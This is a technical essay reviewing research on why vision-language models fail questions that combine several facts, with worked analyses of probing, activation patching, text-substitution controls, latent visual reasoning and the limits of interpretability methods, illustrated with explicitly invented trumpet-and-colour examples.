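Gemma-3-27B chose a valid trio from eight cards only 33.50% of the time, even when it received the cards' contents as text. Average accuracy across the eight models was 12.2% with pictures and 21.3% with text. The failure rate fell from 87.8% to 78.7%, so about nine tenths of it was not due to the pictures. Gemma-3-12B did slightly worse with text than with pictures.

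Pictures matter more in the smaller puzzles. LLaVA-OneVision-7B solved 43% of the four-card puzzles from pictures and 80% from text, so switching to text eliminated well over half of its failures. The study's headline result, on eight-card puzzles, is mainly evidence that these models can't solve a hard constraint problem without writing out intermediate steps.

### What the solution probes may be reading

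Dai and colleagues then tested whether the hidden states encode the solution. They trained a separate linear probe for each item name, using the hidden state at the last prompt position, before the model had written anything. The probe for Item A predicts whether A belongs to the valid trio.

They scored the probes by AUC, the area under a curve that plots true positives against false positives. For Item A, this is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random puzzle whose solution includes the item than to a random puzzle whose solution doesn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With eight cards and pictures, the average AUC over the item names was between 0.685 and 0.729, depending on the model. Probes that predicted whether the model's answer would be valid did worse, at 0.521 to 0.611.

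A probe can reach an AUC of about 0.7 without any information about the solution. Cheap items fit a budget more easily, and items with long compatibility lists are more likely to belong to a compatible trio. In the four-card puzzle above, D is the only item with a single compatible partner, so the length of its list is enough to exclude it. If costs are normally distributed with the same standard deviation for items inside and outside the solution, an AUC of 0.70 requires a difference in average cost of only about three quarters of a standard deviation. Dai and colleagues don't report the obvious control, which is a probe trained only on the attributes printed on each card, without any model.

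The model's own answer may also contain this much information, even when it is wrong. Suppose that, on average, m of the three chosen cards belong to the solution. If we treat the answer as a classifier that marks cards as in or out, its AUC is the average of the share of solution cards it includes and the share of the other five it leaves out:

AUC = ½ [ m/3 + 1 − (3 − m)/5 ] = 0.2 + 4m/15

With m = 2 this is 0.73. So if a model's answers usually contain two of the right cards, they provide as much information about the solution as the probes do. Comparing the probes with the answers would show whether the hidden states contain information that is missing from the answers.

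The scores also vary by item name, which a stored solution would not explain. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average AUC was 0.91 for Item A but 0.62 for Item E. One possible reason is that at the last position of the prompt, the model is preparing the start of its answer, which would often be Item A.

Dai and colleagues say they don't take the probes as evidence of a complete internal solution. But their discussion describes solution information that stays disconnected from the model's answer, and these scores aren't enough to support that claim.

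### Swapping in the states of an easier puzzle

For activation patching, the researchers made one wrong item more tempting. In the example, Item D might originally cost 15, weigh 9 and be green. Making it cheap, light and yellow leaves the valid answer unchanged but can lead a model to choose D. They collected 99 four-card puzzles that Qwen2.5-VL-3B solved in the original version but failed in the tempting one. As the model processed the tempting version, they replaced the hidden states at every position of the prompt with states from either the original version of the same puzzle (a matched donor) or a different puzzle (a mismatched donor).

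At the first layer, matched states corrected 95.96% of the failures and mismatched states corrected none. Both figures follow almost entirely from the design. Once every prompt position holds states from the original puzzle, the later layers are in effect solving that puzzle. The researchers had chosen original puzzles that the model could solve. The mismatched donors had different solutions, so a correct answer to the donor's puzzle would count as wrong.

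Matched states still corrected 87.88% of the failures at layer 24, but only 3.03% at layer 27 (layers are numbered 0 to 35). The researchers replaced states only in the prompt, whereas the model chooses an item's name at a position in its own answer, after some punctuation. That position collects information from the prompt through attention, so a swap at layer 24 can still affect it, but a swap at layer 27 comes too late. The drop therefore shows at which layers information moves from the prompt to the answer, but not where the mistake occurs.

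By layer 24, information about the cards had also spread beyond the picture's positions. States from matched donors produced a higher share of valid answers than states from mismatched donors. The difference was 37 percentage points when the researchers replaced only the states at the picture's positions, 36 points when they replaced only those at the other positions, and 88 points when they replaced both.

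These experiments cover an unusual kind of failure, in which a tempting card makes the model fail a puzzle it could otherwise solve. Qwen2.5-VL-3B failed both versions in 2,828 of the first 3,000 pairs of eight-card puzzles. Those pairs have no successful run to copy from, so matched patching can't show what was missing.

### Giving the model room to write

The most informative control, reported in the appendix, tested Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct on 195 eight-card puzzles. The model chose a valid trio in 5.64% of them when it had to answer at once, and in 48.21% when it could first reason in writing through every card and constraint. Dai and colleagues treat the 51.79% of puzzles it still failed as an integration gap that remains even with reasoning.

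However, only 53.33% of the reasoning runs (104 of 195) ended with a selection that the scoring program could read, and 94 runs were valid. If a valid answer had to be readable, about 90% of the readable selections were right, and 91 of the 101 failures had no readable selection. The 90% figure is probably too high, because the unfinished puzzles may have been harder than average. Still, most of the failures that remain with reasoning seem to come from not finishing. The "Thinking" version of the same model hit its token limit in every run, so its near-zero scores don't show what it can do.

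Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 10.50% when it transcribed all eight cards before choosing, slightly below the 11.75% it scored when choosing directly, although similar two-step prompting had helped with the logic puzzles. When an ordinary program used the same transcriptions to check every trio, the score rose to 96.75%. With the same method, Gemma-3-12B rose from 10.25% to 89.50%, but Gemma-3-4B reached only 0.50% because it usually left some cards out of its transcription.

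The transcriptions must have contained the facts that the puzzles required, but the models failed to search through the combinations. This is a computation failure, so whether it counts as a missing representation or poor use of one depends on whether the solution itself is considered needed information.

### An answer that forms during reasoning

In *From Perception to Integration*, Xu, Tiwari and Zhang (2026) tracked a simpler combined judgment as models reasoned. They showed four recent VLMs scenes with 8 to 12 partly hidden red or blue shapes on each side of a line, and asked which side had more red circles. To answer, a model has to recognise the shapes, match them with their colours, assign them to a side and compare two counts. The models averaged 87.2% to 91.4% without reasoning on separate tests of similar skills, but 58.6% on the combined question, where guessing gives 50%.

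The two scenes in each pair differed only in which shapes had which colours, so the correct side changed. The table gives the share of pairs in which a model got both scenes right. The last column leaves out runs that reached the token limit, which were all counted as wrong in the original scores.

| Model | Both right, no reasoning | Both right, with reasoning | Runs that hit the limit | Single pictures right in the other runs |
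|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 26% | 67% | 19.0% | 98.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 36% | 89% | 5.5% | 99.5% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 7% | 57% | 0% | 73.5% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 15% | 34% | 42.0% | 94.0% |

Guessing would get both pictures right 25% of the time, but Gemma-4-E4B did so only 7% of the time because it nearly always gave the same side for both. With reasoning, three of the models were almost always right when they finished, as in the card puzzles.

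To see when the answer appeared, Xu and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the correct side at five points, from the end of the prompt to the position just before the final choice. They also cut off the written reasoning at each point and made the model answer. Before reasoning, neither method was accurate in all four models, but both were by the last word of the reasoning.

The second method leaves the written text in place. A model that has written "three on the left, five on the right" can answer by reading its own words, so a correct answer doesn't show that its earlier hidden states contained the answer. The probes also read only one layer at one position, and the answer might have been detectable elsewhere before reasoning began. Still, the models' near-random direct answers and the weak early probe results both suggest that the answer was missing at first, and both improved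 as the text grew.

Cutting reasoning short also loses some correct answers on ordinary questions. Xu and colleagues built a detector that stops the model once an answer seems ready. On a benchmark of 1,500 questions, it left Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy almost unchanged while using about an eighth of the reasoning. The model gained 96 correct answers on questions where full reasoning had run out of tokens, but lost 95 on questions where full reasoning had finished.

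### Intermediate steps without words

Many visual properties are harder to put into words than counts and colours. In *Look Light, Think Heavy*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that written reasoning raised scores by 6.1% on mathematical questions and 4.9% on questions about several images, but lowered them by 4.8% on counting and 4.6% on locating objects. They tested older models, such as Qwen2.5-VL and GPT-4.1. In *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning*, Budny, Ghods and colleagues (2025) asked models to describe pictures and count overlapping shapes, and found that the models counted better when each shape had its own colour. This fits their view that models examine the objects in a scene one at a time only if the objects can be told apart in words.

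Latent visual reasoning tries to avoid this limit by having the model produce extra vectors that serve as a visual working memory. Developers train these vectors to match the encoder's output for a helper picture, usually an enlarged part of the original. In *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) tested four such systems by replacing the vectors with noise, zeros or vectors from an unrelated picture. For every system and benchmark, at least one of these replacements changed accuracy by no more than two points.

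Supplying the correct vectors barely helped, so the models' failure to generate them well probably wasn't the main reason they were useless. The accuracy of one system, ILVR, rose from 62% to 63%, and the largest gain for any system was from 73% to 77%. That system scored 78% when the researchers skipped the vectors. Taken alone, this would suggest that the models would not benefit from the missing representation.

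Viveiros and colleagues trace the result to the training data. An enlarged part of a picture adds little when the model already has the whole picture, so the models never learned to rely on it. They retrained one system on puzzles that show a shape before and after a rotation and require the model to apply the same rotation to another shape. The helper picture demonstrates the rotation. The model scored 86% with the correct vectors and 33% with its own vectors, compared with 25% for guessing.

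The missing representation clearly matters in this experiment, because the model succeeds when it is given the right vectors and fails when it has to produce them. The vectors it produced were nearly identical across puzzles, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98. However, the helper picture may already solve much of the puzzle, so the 86% measures how well the model uses a step it was given.

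*Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026) reports a similar weakness in a system called Monet. When its vectors were the only input, answers to questions about the picture were less accurate than guesses from the text alone. There is still better evidence that current models can build an intermediate representation through written reasoning than through such vectors.

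### When the measurement takes place

A probe at the end of the prompt can miss a representation that the model builds later. Its result is correct for that point in the text, but it doesn't mean that the model can't form the representation. The same problem arose across layers, where the identity of a pictured glacier was missing in early layers and present in later ones. With written reasoning, a representation can also form as the text grows, because the model makes another pass through all its layers for each new word.

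How much the timing of a probe matters depends on the question. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports that probes on the language model DeepSeek-R1 could decode its final answer to general-knowledge questions before it began reasoning. On a harder set of science questions, the answer became decodable much more gradually. A probe at the end of the prompt may therefore be adequate for easy questions, but it would probably come too early for the card puzzles.

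Measuring later risks having the probe read only the next word. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, studied text puzzles in which a model names several candidates before it settles on one. Just before Qwen3.5-4B named a wrong candidate, a probe identified that candidate 96.6% of the time, while a probe for the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, close to chance. The probe could not read the final answer 16 tokens before the model first named it in its conclusion, but could read it 85.7% of the time one token before. A high score near the end of the red-circle reasoning could also come from the probe reading the next word. In Qwen3-8B on general-knowledge questions, however, the final answer was easier to read than the next candidate.

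Patching can test whether a state formed during reasoning does more than predict the next word. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) inserted hidden states from a text model's written reasoning, one at a time, into runs where the model had to answer directly. They then turned the last hidden state of each direct run towards the states that had produced the right answer and away from those that had not. For LLaMA 3.1 8B, this raised average accuracy over 25 tasks from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% for ordinary written reasoning.

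The researchers used the known answers to select the states, and each question had about 200 tokens of reasoning to select from, so some states would succeed by luck. A direction averaged over all the questions in a task gave no gain. The 85% therefore doesn't estimate what the model could achieve unaided, but it supports the idea that reasoning produces states that a direct run lacks but can use when given them.

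For the card puzzles, nobody has yet traced the solution through the reasoning in this way. The increase from 5.64% to 48.21% came with the same weights and pictures, so the model could often build for itself whatever was missing when it had to answer immediately.

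## Which experiments separate the two explanations

The simple question about the sounding trumpet shows how the experiments fit together. Suppose a model gets the picture of four instruments and a recording of one, and has to choose between red, blue, green and yellow. In separate tests, it correctly names the instrument in a recording 96% of the time and the colour of a named instrument 97% of the time. On the joint question, it scores 41%. All the numbers in this example are invented.

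### The score to expect

If errors in hearing and seeing are independent, and the model guesses among the four colours after an error, it should score

0.96 × 0.97 + (1 − 0.96 × 0.97) × 0.25 ≈ 0.931 + 0.017 ≈ 95%

The allowance for guessing is generous, because a model that mistakes the trumpet for the drum will probably answer "green", which is wrong. A figure of 93% may be more realistic. Whether the two kinds of error are independent hardly matters, because even if they never occurred on the same question, they would affect at most 4% + 3% = 7% of the questions.

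The observed score is therefore more than 50 points too low. Let j be the share of questions on which the model combines the facts as well as expected, and suppose it guesses on the rest:

0.41 = 0.95j + 0.25(1 − j), so j ≈ 23%

### Changing the question and the inputs

The easiest experiments vary the wording, the answer format and the amount of reasoning allowed. They come first because their results determine what to test next. A large gain from changing only the wording or format suggests an output failure. A gain from written reasoning is harder to interpret, because once the model has written "trumpet", it only has to find the colour of a named instrument. It may therefore succeed even if it never links the sound to the picture when it answers directly. If none of these changes helps, all four places of failure remain possible.

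The tester next asks about each component separately on the same inputs, as in the card puzzles. The model has to name the instrument while the picture is present, and give the trumpet's colour while the recording is present. Suppose it now names the instrument correctly only 42% of the time. If it then gives the colour of whichever instrument it identified, it should score 0.42 × 0.97 ≈ 41% on the joint question, which leaves no failure to combine to explain. If both component scores stay above 95%, a missing component is unlikely but still possible, because the model answers each question in a separate run.

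Text substitution should replace one modality at a time. Replacing the recording with the word "trumpet" just repeats the colour question, on which the model already scores 97%. Keeping the recording and replacing the picture with a list such as "violin: red, trumpet: blue" is more informative. A high score would mean that the model can connect a sound with words but not with a picture. A low score would suggest that it can't use what it hears in any further step, whatever form the colours take. Neither result would show whether the link is absent or forms too late, because text also makes the colours available from the first layer.

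### Reading the hidden states

The probes should use the joint prompt and cover every layer. One set tests for the components (the instrument heard and the colour of each pictured instrument), another for the link (the place of the sounding instrument), and a third for the answer.

The pictures should show every instrument equally often in each colour and each place, so that neither the sound nor any single pictured instrument predicts the answer. A linear probe trained in the usual way on hidden states that hold the components separately should then score near 25%, so a high score for the answer would be good evidence that the model itself had combined them. The question should have the same wording every time, so that the wording provides no clue to the answer. The probe's test should include combinations absent from its training, such as blue trumpets.

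Changing one input after training the probe can also show whether its readings depend on that input. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on a robot-control model to read how much of a task remained. The probe fitted the data almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.95 out of 1, but its readings stayed nearly the same when they changed the object named in the instruction. It was probably relying on the camera images alone. In the trumpet example, the tester would play a different recording with the same picture and check that the readings from the probes for the link and the answer change.

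Bhardwaj and colleagues then added examples with swapped instructions to the probe's training data and labelled them all as showing no progress. The new probe did respond to the instruction, but its R² fell to 0.33. It may also have learned to detect a mismatch between the instruction and the robot's behaviour, which is not the same as measuring progress.

Together, the probes' results can indicate which of the four places the failure is in, but they don't show what information the model uses. Huang and Chang's shape-counting network, for example, contained readable counts that had no effect on its answer.

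### Changing the hidden states

Patching can test what the model uses, and choosing the run to copy from carefully can also separate the link from the answer. Suppose the model hears a trumpet recording and sees a picture with a blue trumpet at the top left and a yellow guitar at the bottom right, and it wrongly answers "red". When a second picture swaps only the two instruments' colors and the recording stays the same, the model correctly answers "yellow". The researcher copies a hidden state from the successful run into the failed one, at a position after both the picture and the recording.

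| Answer after patching | What the copied state probably carried |
|---|---|
| "blue" | The identity or place of the sounding instrument; later layers took the colour from the original picture |
| "yellow" | The finished answer from the other run |
| "red" | Neither, or nothing that the later layers used |

This requires successful runs to copy from, which are scarce on hard tasks. Dai and colleagues had only six usable pairs for Gemma-3-4B and ten for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on eight-card puzzles.

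The direction of patching also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that restoring a state in a failed run tests whether it is sufficient for the right answer, while damaging it in a successful run tests whether it is necessary. The trumpet question requires both the sound and the picture. If a run has both wrong, restoring only one won't fix the answer, but damaging either one in a successful run will spoil it. If the model instead stores the trumpet's identity twice and needs only one copy, restoring one copy is enough to fix the answer, and damaging one has no effect.

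Later components can also compensate when a state is removed. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which this compensation replaced about 70% of the lost effect, so a small drop after removal doesn't prove that the state was unimportant.

Adding a fixed vector is a less suitable test of the link. In *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026) took the average difference between hidden states for pictures with and without a concept, and added it to the hidden states of six VLMs. At each model's best layer, this made the models name an added object 59% of the time on average, but an abstract concept such as justice only 25%. The sounding instrument's position varies between pictures, so averaging over many pictures would mostly cancel it out.

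Some interventions add no information. For example, a researcher can block attention from the final position to the picture in the last few layers. If that corrects the answer, the model must already have taken in the information it needed, and a later step caused the error.

### Training one part at a time

Training comes last because it changes the model under study. The researcher first trains only the adapters and then, starting again from the original model, only the language model. In both cases, the researcher increases the number of examples from a few dozen to several thousand and tests the model on instruments and colours absent from the training.

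Each adapter processes a single modality, so training an adapter can't teach it to connect the sound with the picture. If training only the adapters lets the model answer the joint question, the language model could already make that connection when it received vectors in a suitable form. If the answers improve only when the language model is trained, its own processing had to change. As with emotion recognition in Ultravox, a fast gain suggests that the model already had the information but didn't use it, while a slow gain suggests that it learned a new link. Speed is weaker evidence than the interventions, since a model may also learn something new quickly.

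### What each place of failure predicts

The component column in this table assumes that the model has lost the identity of the instrument in the recording.

| Experiment | Component | Link | Computation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New wording or format, no written reasoning | No gain | Little gain | Little gain | Often a large gain |
| Component questions on the same inputs | One fails | All right | All right | All right |
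| Recording kept, colours listed in text | No gain | Gain if only the picture is hard to connect | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Probes for the components | One fails | Succeed | Succeed | Succeed |
| Probe for the link | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Probe for the answer | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Link copied from a successful run | Gain | Gain | No gain | No gain |
| Only the adapters trained | Gain if the encoder kept the fact | Gain if the new vectors are easier to connect | Little gain | Little gain |
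| Only the language model trained | No gain if the adapter lost the fact | Slow gain | Slow gain | Fast gain |

No row separates all four columns. A failed probe for the link and a gain from copying the link could each result from a missing component or a missing link. Probing for the components can tell these two cases apart, but it can't distinguish a missing link from a failure later in the model. Most of the entries also have exceptions. For example, copying the link into an earlier layer might fix a computation failure that occurs because the link forms too late.

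### Three invented sets of results

Suppose three models all score 41% on the joint question and do equally well on the separate components. The probe scores below cover only questions that the model answered wrongly, because an average over all questions could hide what is missing when the model fails. A probe that guessed would score about 25%.

| Invented result | Model A | Model B | Model C |
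|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 12 prompts, no written reasoning | 43% | 49% | 45% |
| With written reasoning | 92% | 93% | 91% |
| Instrument named with the picture present | 95% | 95% | 94% |
| Recording kept, colours listed in text | 94% | 92% | 70% |
| Probe: instrument heard | 94% | 95% | 93% |
| Probe: its place in the picture | 27% | 92% | 57% |
| Probe: colour of the answer | 24% | 89% | 40% |
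| Wrong answers corrected by copying the place | 84% | 4% | 38% |
| Wrong answers corrected by blocking late attention to the picture | 3% | 85% | 21% |
| Examples needed to reach 90% by training the language model | 8,000 | 60 | 900 |

Model A lacks a representation of the link between the sound and the picture. Its hidden states record which instrument played, but not where that instrument is in the picture. When the researcher copies in hidden states that record the location, the later layers find the colour and the model usually answers correctly. Model A could still record the location in a form that the probes missed. But the copied states came from the same model, so its later layers can evidently use the form in which it normally records location.

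Model B has a reasoning gap. Its hidden states contain the right colour even when it answers wrongly, and copying in the place has no effect because the place was already there. Blocking attention in the late layers corrects 85% of the errors without adding any information, so the last layers must have been replacing the right colour with another one from the picture.

Models A and B look nearly the same in the rows that use only their answers. Both improve enormously with written reasoning and do well when the colours are in text, so a researcher with only those results might give them the same diagnosis.

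The results don't show which explanation fits Model C. A probe score of 57% could mean that the place is recorded clearly in (57 − 25)/75 ≈ 43% of the failures and not at all in the rest, or that it is recorded weakly in all of them. The 38% correction rate is little help, because patching would correct 33% even if it only replaced each wrong answer with one of the other three colours at random. The researcher could copy states from unrelated runs to measure that baseline, then check whether the real copies work mainly where the probe failed to find the place. If they did, C would probably have a mixture of failures like those of A and B.

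### Where patching can mislead

Verdicts like these depend on the patches working through the model's normal computation. That is less certain when a researcher replaces only one direction in a hidden state, especially one found by searching for whatever changes the answer. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a search can find a direction that the model doesn't normally use. Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units that returns its input x unchanged:

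hidden units = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × unit 1 + 2 × unit 2 + 1 × unit 3 = x

Unit 3 carries the signal to the output. Unit 1 follows the input but can't affect the output, and unit 2 could affect the output but is zero in every normal run. If we patch a run with input 1 from a run with input 5, along the direction that combines units 1 and 2 equally, the hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the same output as for input 5, although neither patched unit carries the signal to the output in a normal run.

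They found a similar effect in GPT-2 small, with a direction that seemed to encode which of two names came first in a sentence. Patching it in part of layer 8 reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but by only 13.5% after they removed the portion of the direction that can't affect the output. Replacing that part of the layer entirely made the preference 8% stronger. A direction in the full hidden state after the same layer had a large effect in all three versions of the test, so they recommend patching there, since all later layers build on that state.

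In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to the word "illusion" and consider these results ordinary facts about how networks spread information over many units. They calculate that even unit 3 in the three-unit network would fail the removal check, keeping only 20% of its effect.

This calculation is a weak argument against the check. By the same arithmetic, the misleading direction keeps 40%. If we rescale the remaining portions to length 1, as the original code does, both directions keep 100%. With a single output, the useful portion of every direction points the same way, so the small network can't show whether the check works in a large one. Wu and colleagues have a better point about GPT-2, where patching the suspicious direction changed the model's choice of name in only 4.2% of cases. They regard this as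 a null result. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share such a signal, so a component can matter even if patching it alone doesn't change the choice.

A patch can also create a hidden state that the model would never produce by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. If the natural states for a class fill a circle of radius 1 around zero, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural. Combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the circle. The change is harmless if later layers ignore it, but it may activate a pathway that ordinary inputs do not. An unnatural state does little to weaken the claim that a state can change the answer, but it may undermine a claim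 about how the model normally reaches that answer.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured the problem by planting silent pathways in four text models with up to 7 billion parameters. They knew which successful patches depended on these pathways, so they could test methods for detecting such patches. Measuring the distance from a patched state to the nearest natural one detected these patches poorly, and on a pronoun task it did worse than chance in every model. Restricting later neurons to their normal ranges and checking whether the answer stayed the same worked better, but this became unreliable when the planted pathway kept every neuron within its range.

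In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one task when the search had to avoid the directions most likely to carry the real signal. The risk therefore seems greatest for directions found by such a search and smaller for whole states copied between similar runs, though the test can't detect every hidden pathway.

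A more flexible search makes the problem worse. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently powerful non-linear map can match any network to any algorithm. In its experiments, such maps reached 100% accuracy on a task about names, even though the language models had random weights. A researcher could therefore "find" the link between the trumpet sound and the picture in an untrained network. Repeating the search on an untrained copy of the model would reveal such a false finding.

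### Explanations that the tools cannot tell apart

Some explanations fit the results equally well even when every experiment works as intended. Suppose a model stores the trumpet's identity in two places, and either is enough to produce the answer. Ordinary runs can't show whether the model uses one place, the other or both. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) analyses a small system of this kind and finds that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help, because the two single-place explanations are equally simple. Changing one place while leaving the other alone can distinguish them. Without that experiment, a researcher should report all the explanations that fit.

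*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) suggests that this problem persists in larger models, specifically Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. According to *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), alternative explanations are common when a language model's confidence in its answer is low and less common when it is high. Models that fail at joint questions often have low confidence, so their failures may be especially hard to trace to one cause.

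The question of whether the adapter or the language model is at fault can be undecidable for a different reason. Suppose that multiplying the adapter's output by a matrix M corrects the model. In the notation for the whole chain, the repaired model is

answer = L(M · A(E(X)), C)

M could be correcting either an adapter that produced unsuitable vectors or a language model that used suitable vectors poorly. The repaired model is the same in both cases, so its success doesn't show which component was at fault. Using text as a practical standard, it is reasonable to attribute the failure to the adapter if the language model handles text well and the adapter's vectors are very different from text vectors, though this is partly a convention.

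The same ambiguity affects the strength of a signal. In the simplest case, doubling the part of a hidden state that records the trumpet's place has the same effect as doubling the weights applied to it. "The link is represented too weakly" and "the later layers are not sensitive enough to the link" may then describe the same fact. If the link were weak in all of Model C's failures, it might be impossible to separate the two explanations.

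### Models with closed weights

People who can use a model only through its developer's service can't probe or patch it, but they can run experiments that require only its answers. These include all of the behavioural controls of Dai and colleagues. A tester can also supply the link in words, by telling the model that the sound comes from the instrument at the top left. If that brings the score up to 95%, the model can do the remaining steps. This test is the closest behavioural equivalent to copying the link from another run, except that the information arrives as text.

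The pattern of answers can reveal more than the average. Suppose the tester plays all four recordings with each picture. A model that ignores the sound gives the same answer four times and gets exactly one right. A score of 41% could then mean that the model combines sound and picture perfectly for about 21% of the pictures and ignores the sound for the rest:

0.21 × 1 + 0.79 × 0.25 ≈ 41%

The model could instead have a 41% chance of answering each question correctly, in which case it would get all four right for only 0.41⁴ ≈ 3% of the pictures. If it succeeds completely on some pictures and ignores the sound on others, the next step is to check what those pictures have in common.

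Psychologists have faced similar limits with people. *Distinguishing theories of representation* (Hayes-Roth, 1978) disputes Anderson's argument that behaviour can't distinguish between theories of how memory represents things. One assumption it rejects is that each state in one theory corresponds to exactly one state in the other. That assumption fails when a model has lost a component. If a model has the same hidden states for a trumpet and a cornet, no prompt will make it tell them apart, whereas a model that keeps the difference may reveal it under some prompt. Behaviour can therefore show that a component is present. It is much less useful for testing whether a link is missing, because a model that succeeds with a new prompt may have formed the link only in response to that prompt.

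An open model with a similar design can suggest where to look, but its results may not transfer. In the card puzzles, the advantage of copying states from the matching puzzle had disappeared by about 60% of the way through Gemma-3-4B, but it lasted until at least 85% of the way through InternVL3-8B. Fine-tuning through a developer's service would separate the two explanations only if the customer could choose which part of the model to train. The most direct solution is for the developer to run the probes and patches on questions that outsiders have written and kept secret until the test, and to publish the results with those of the controls.
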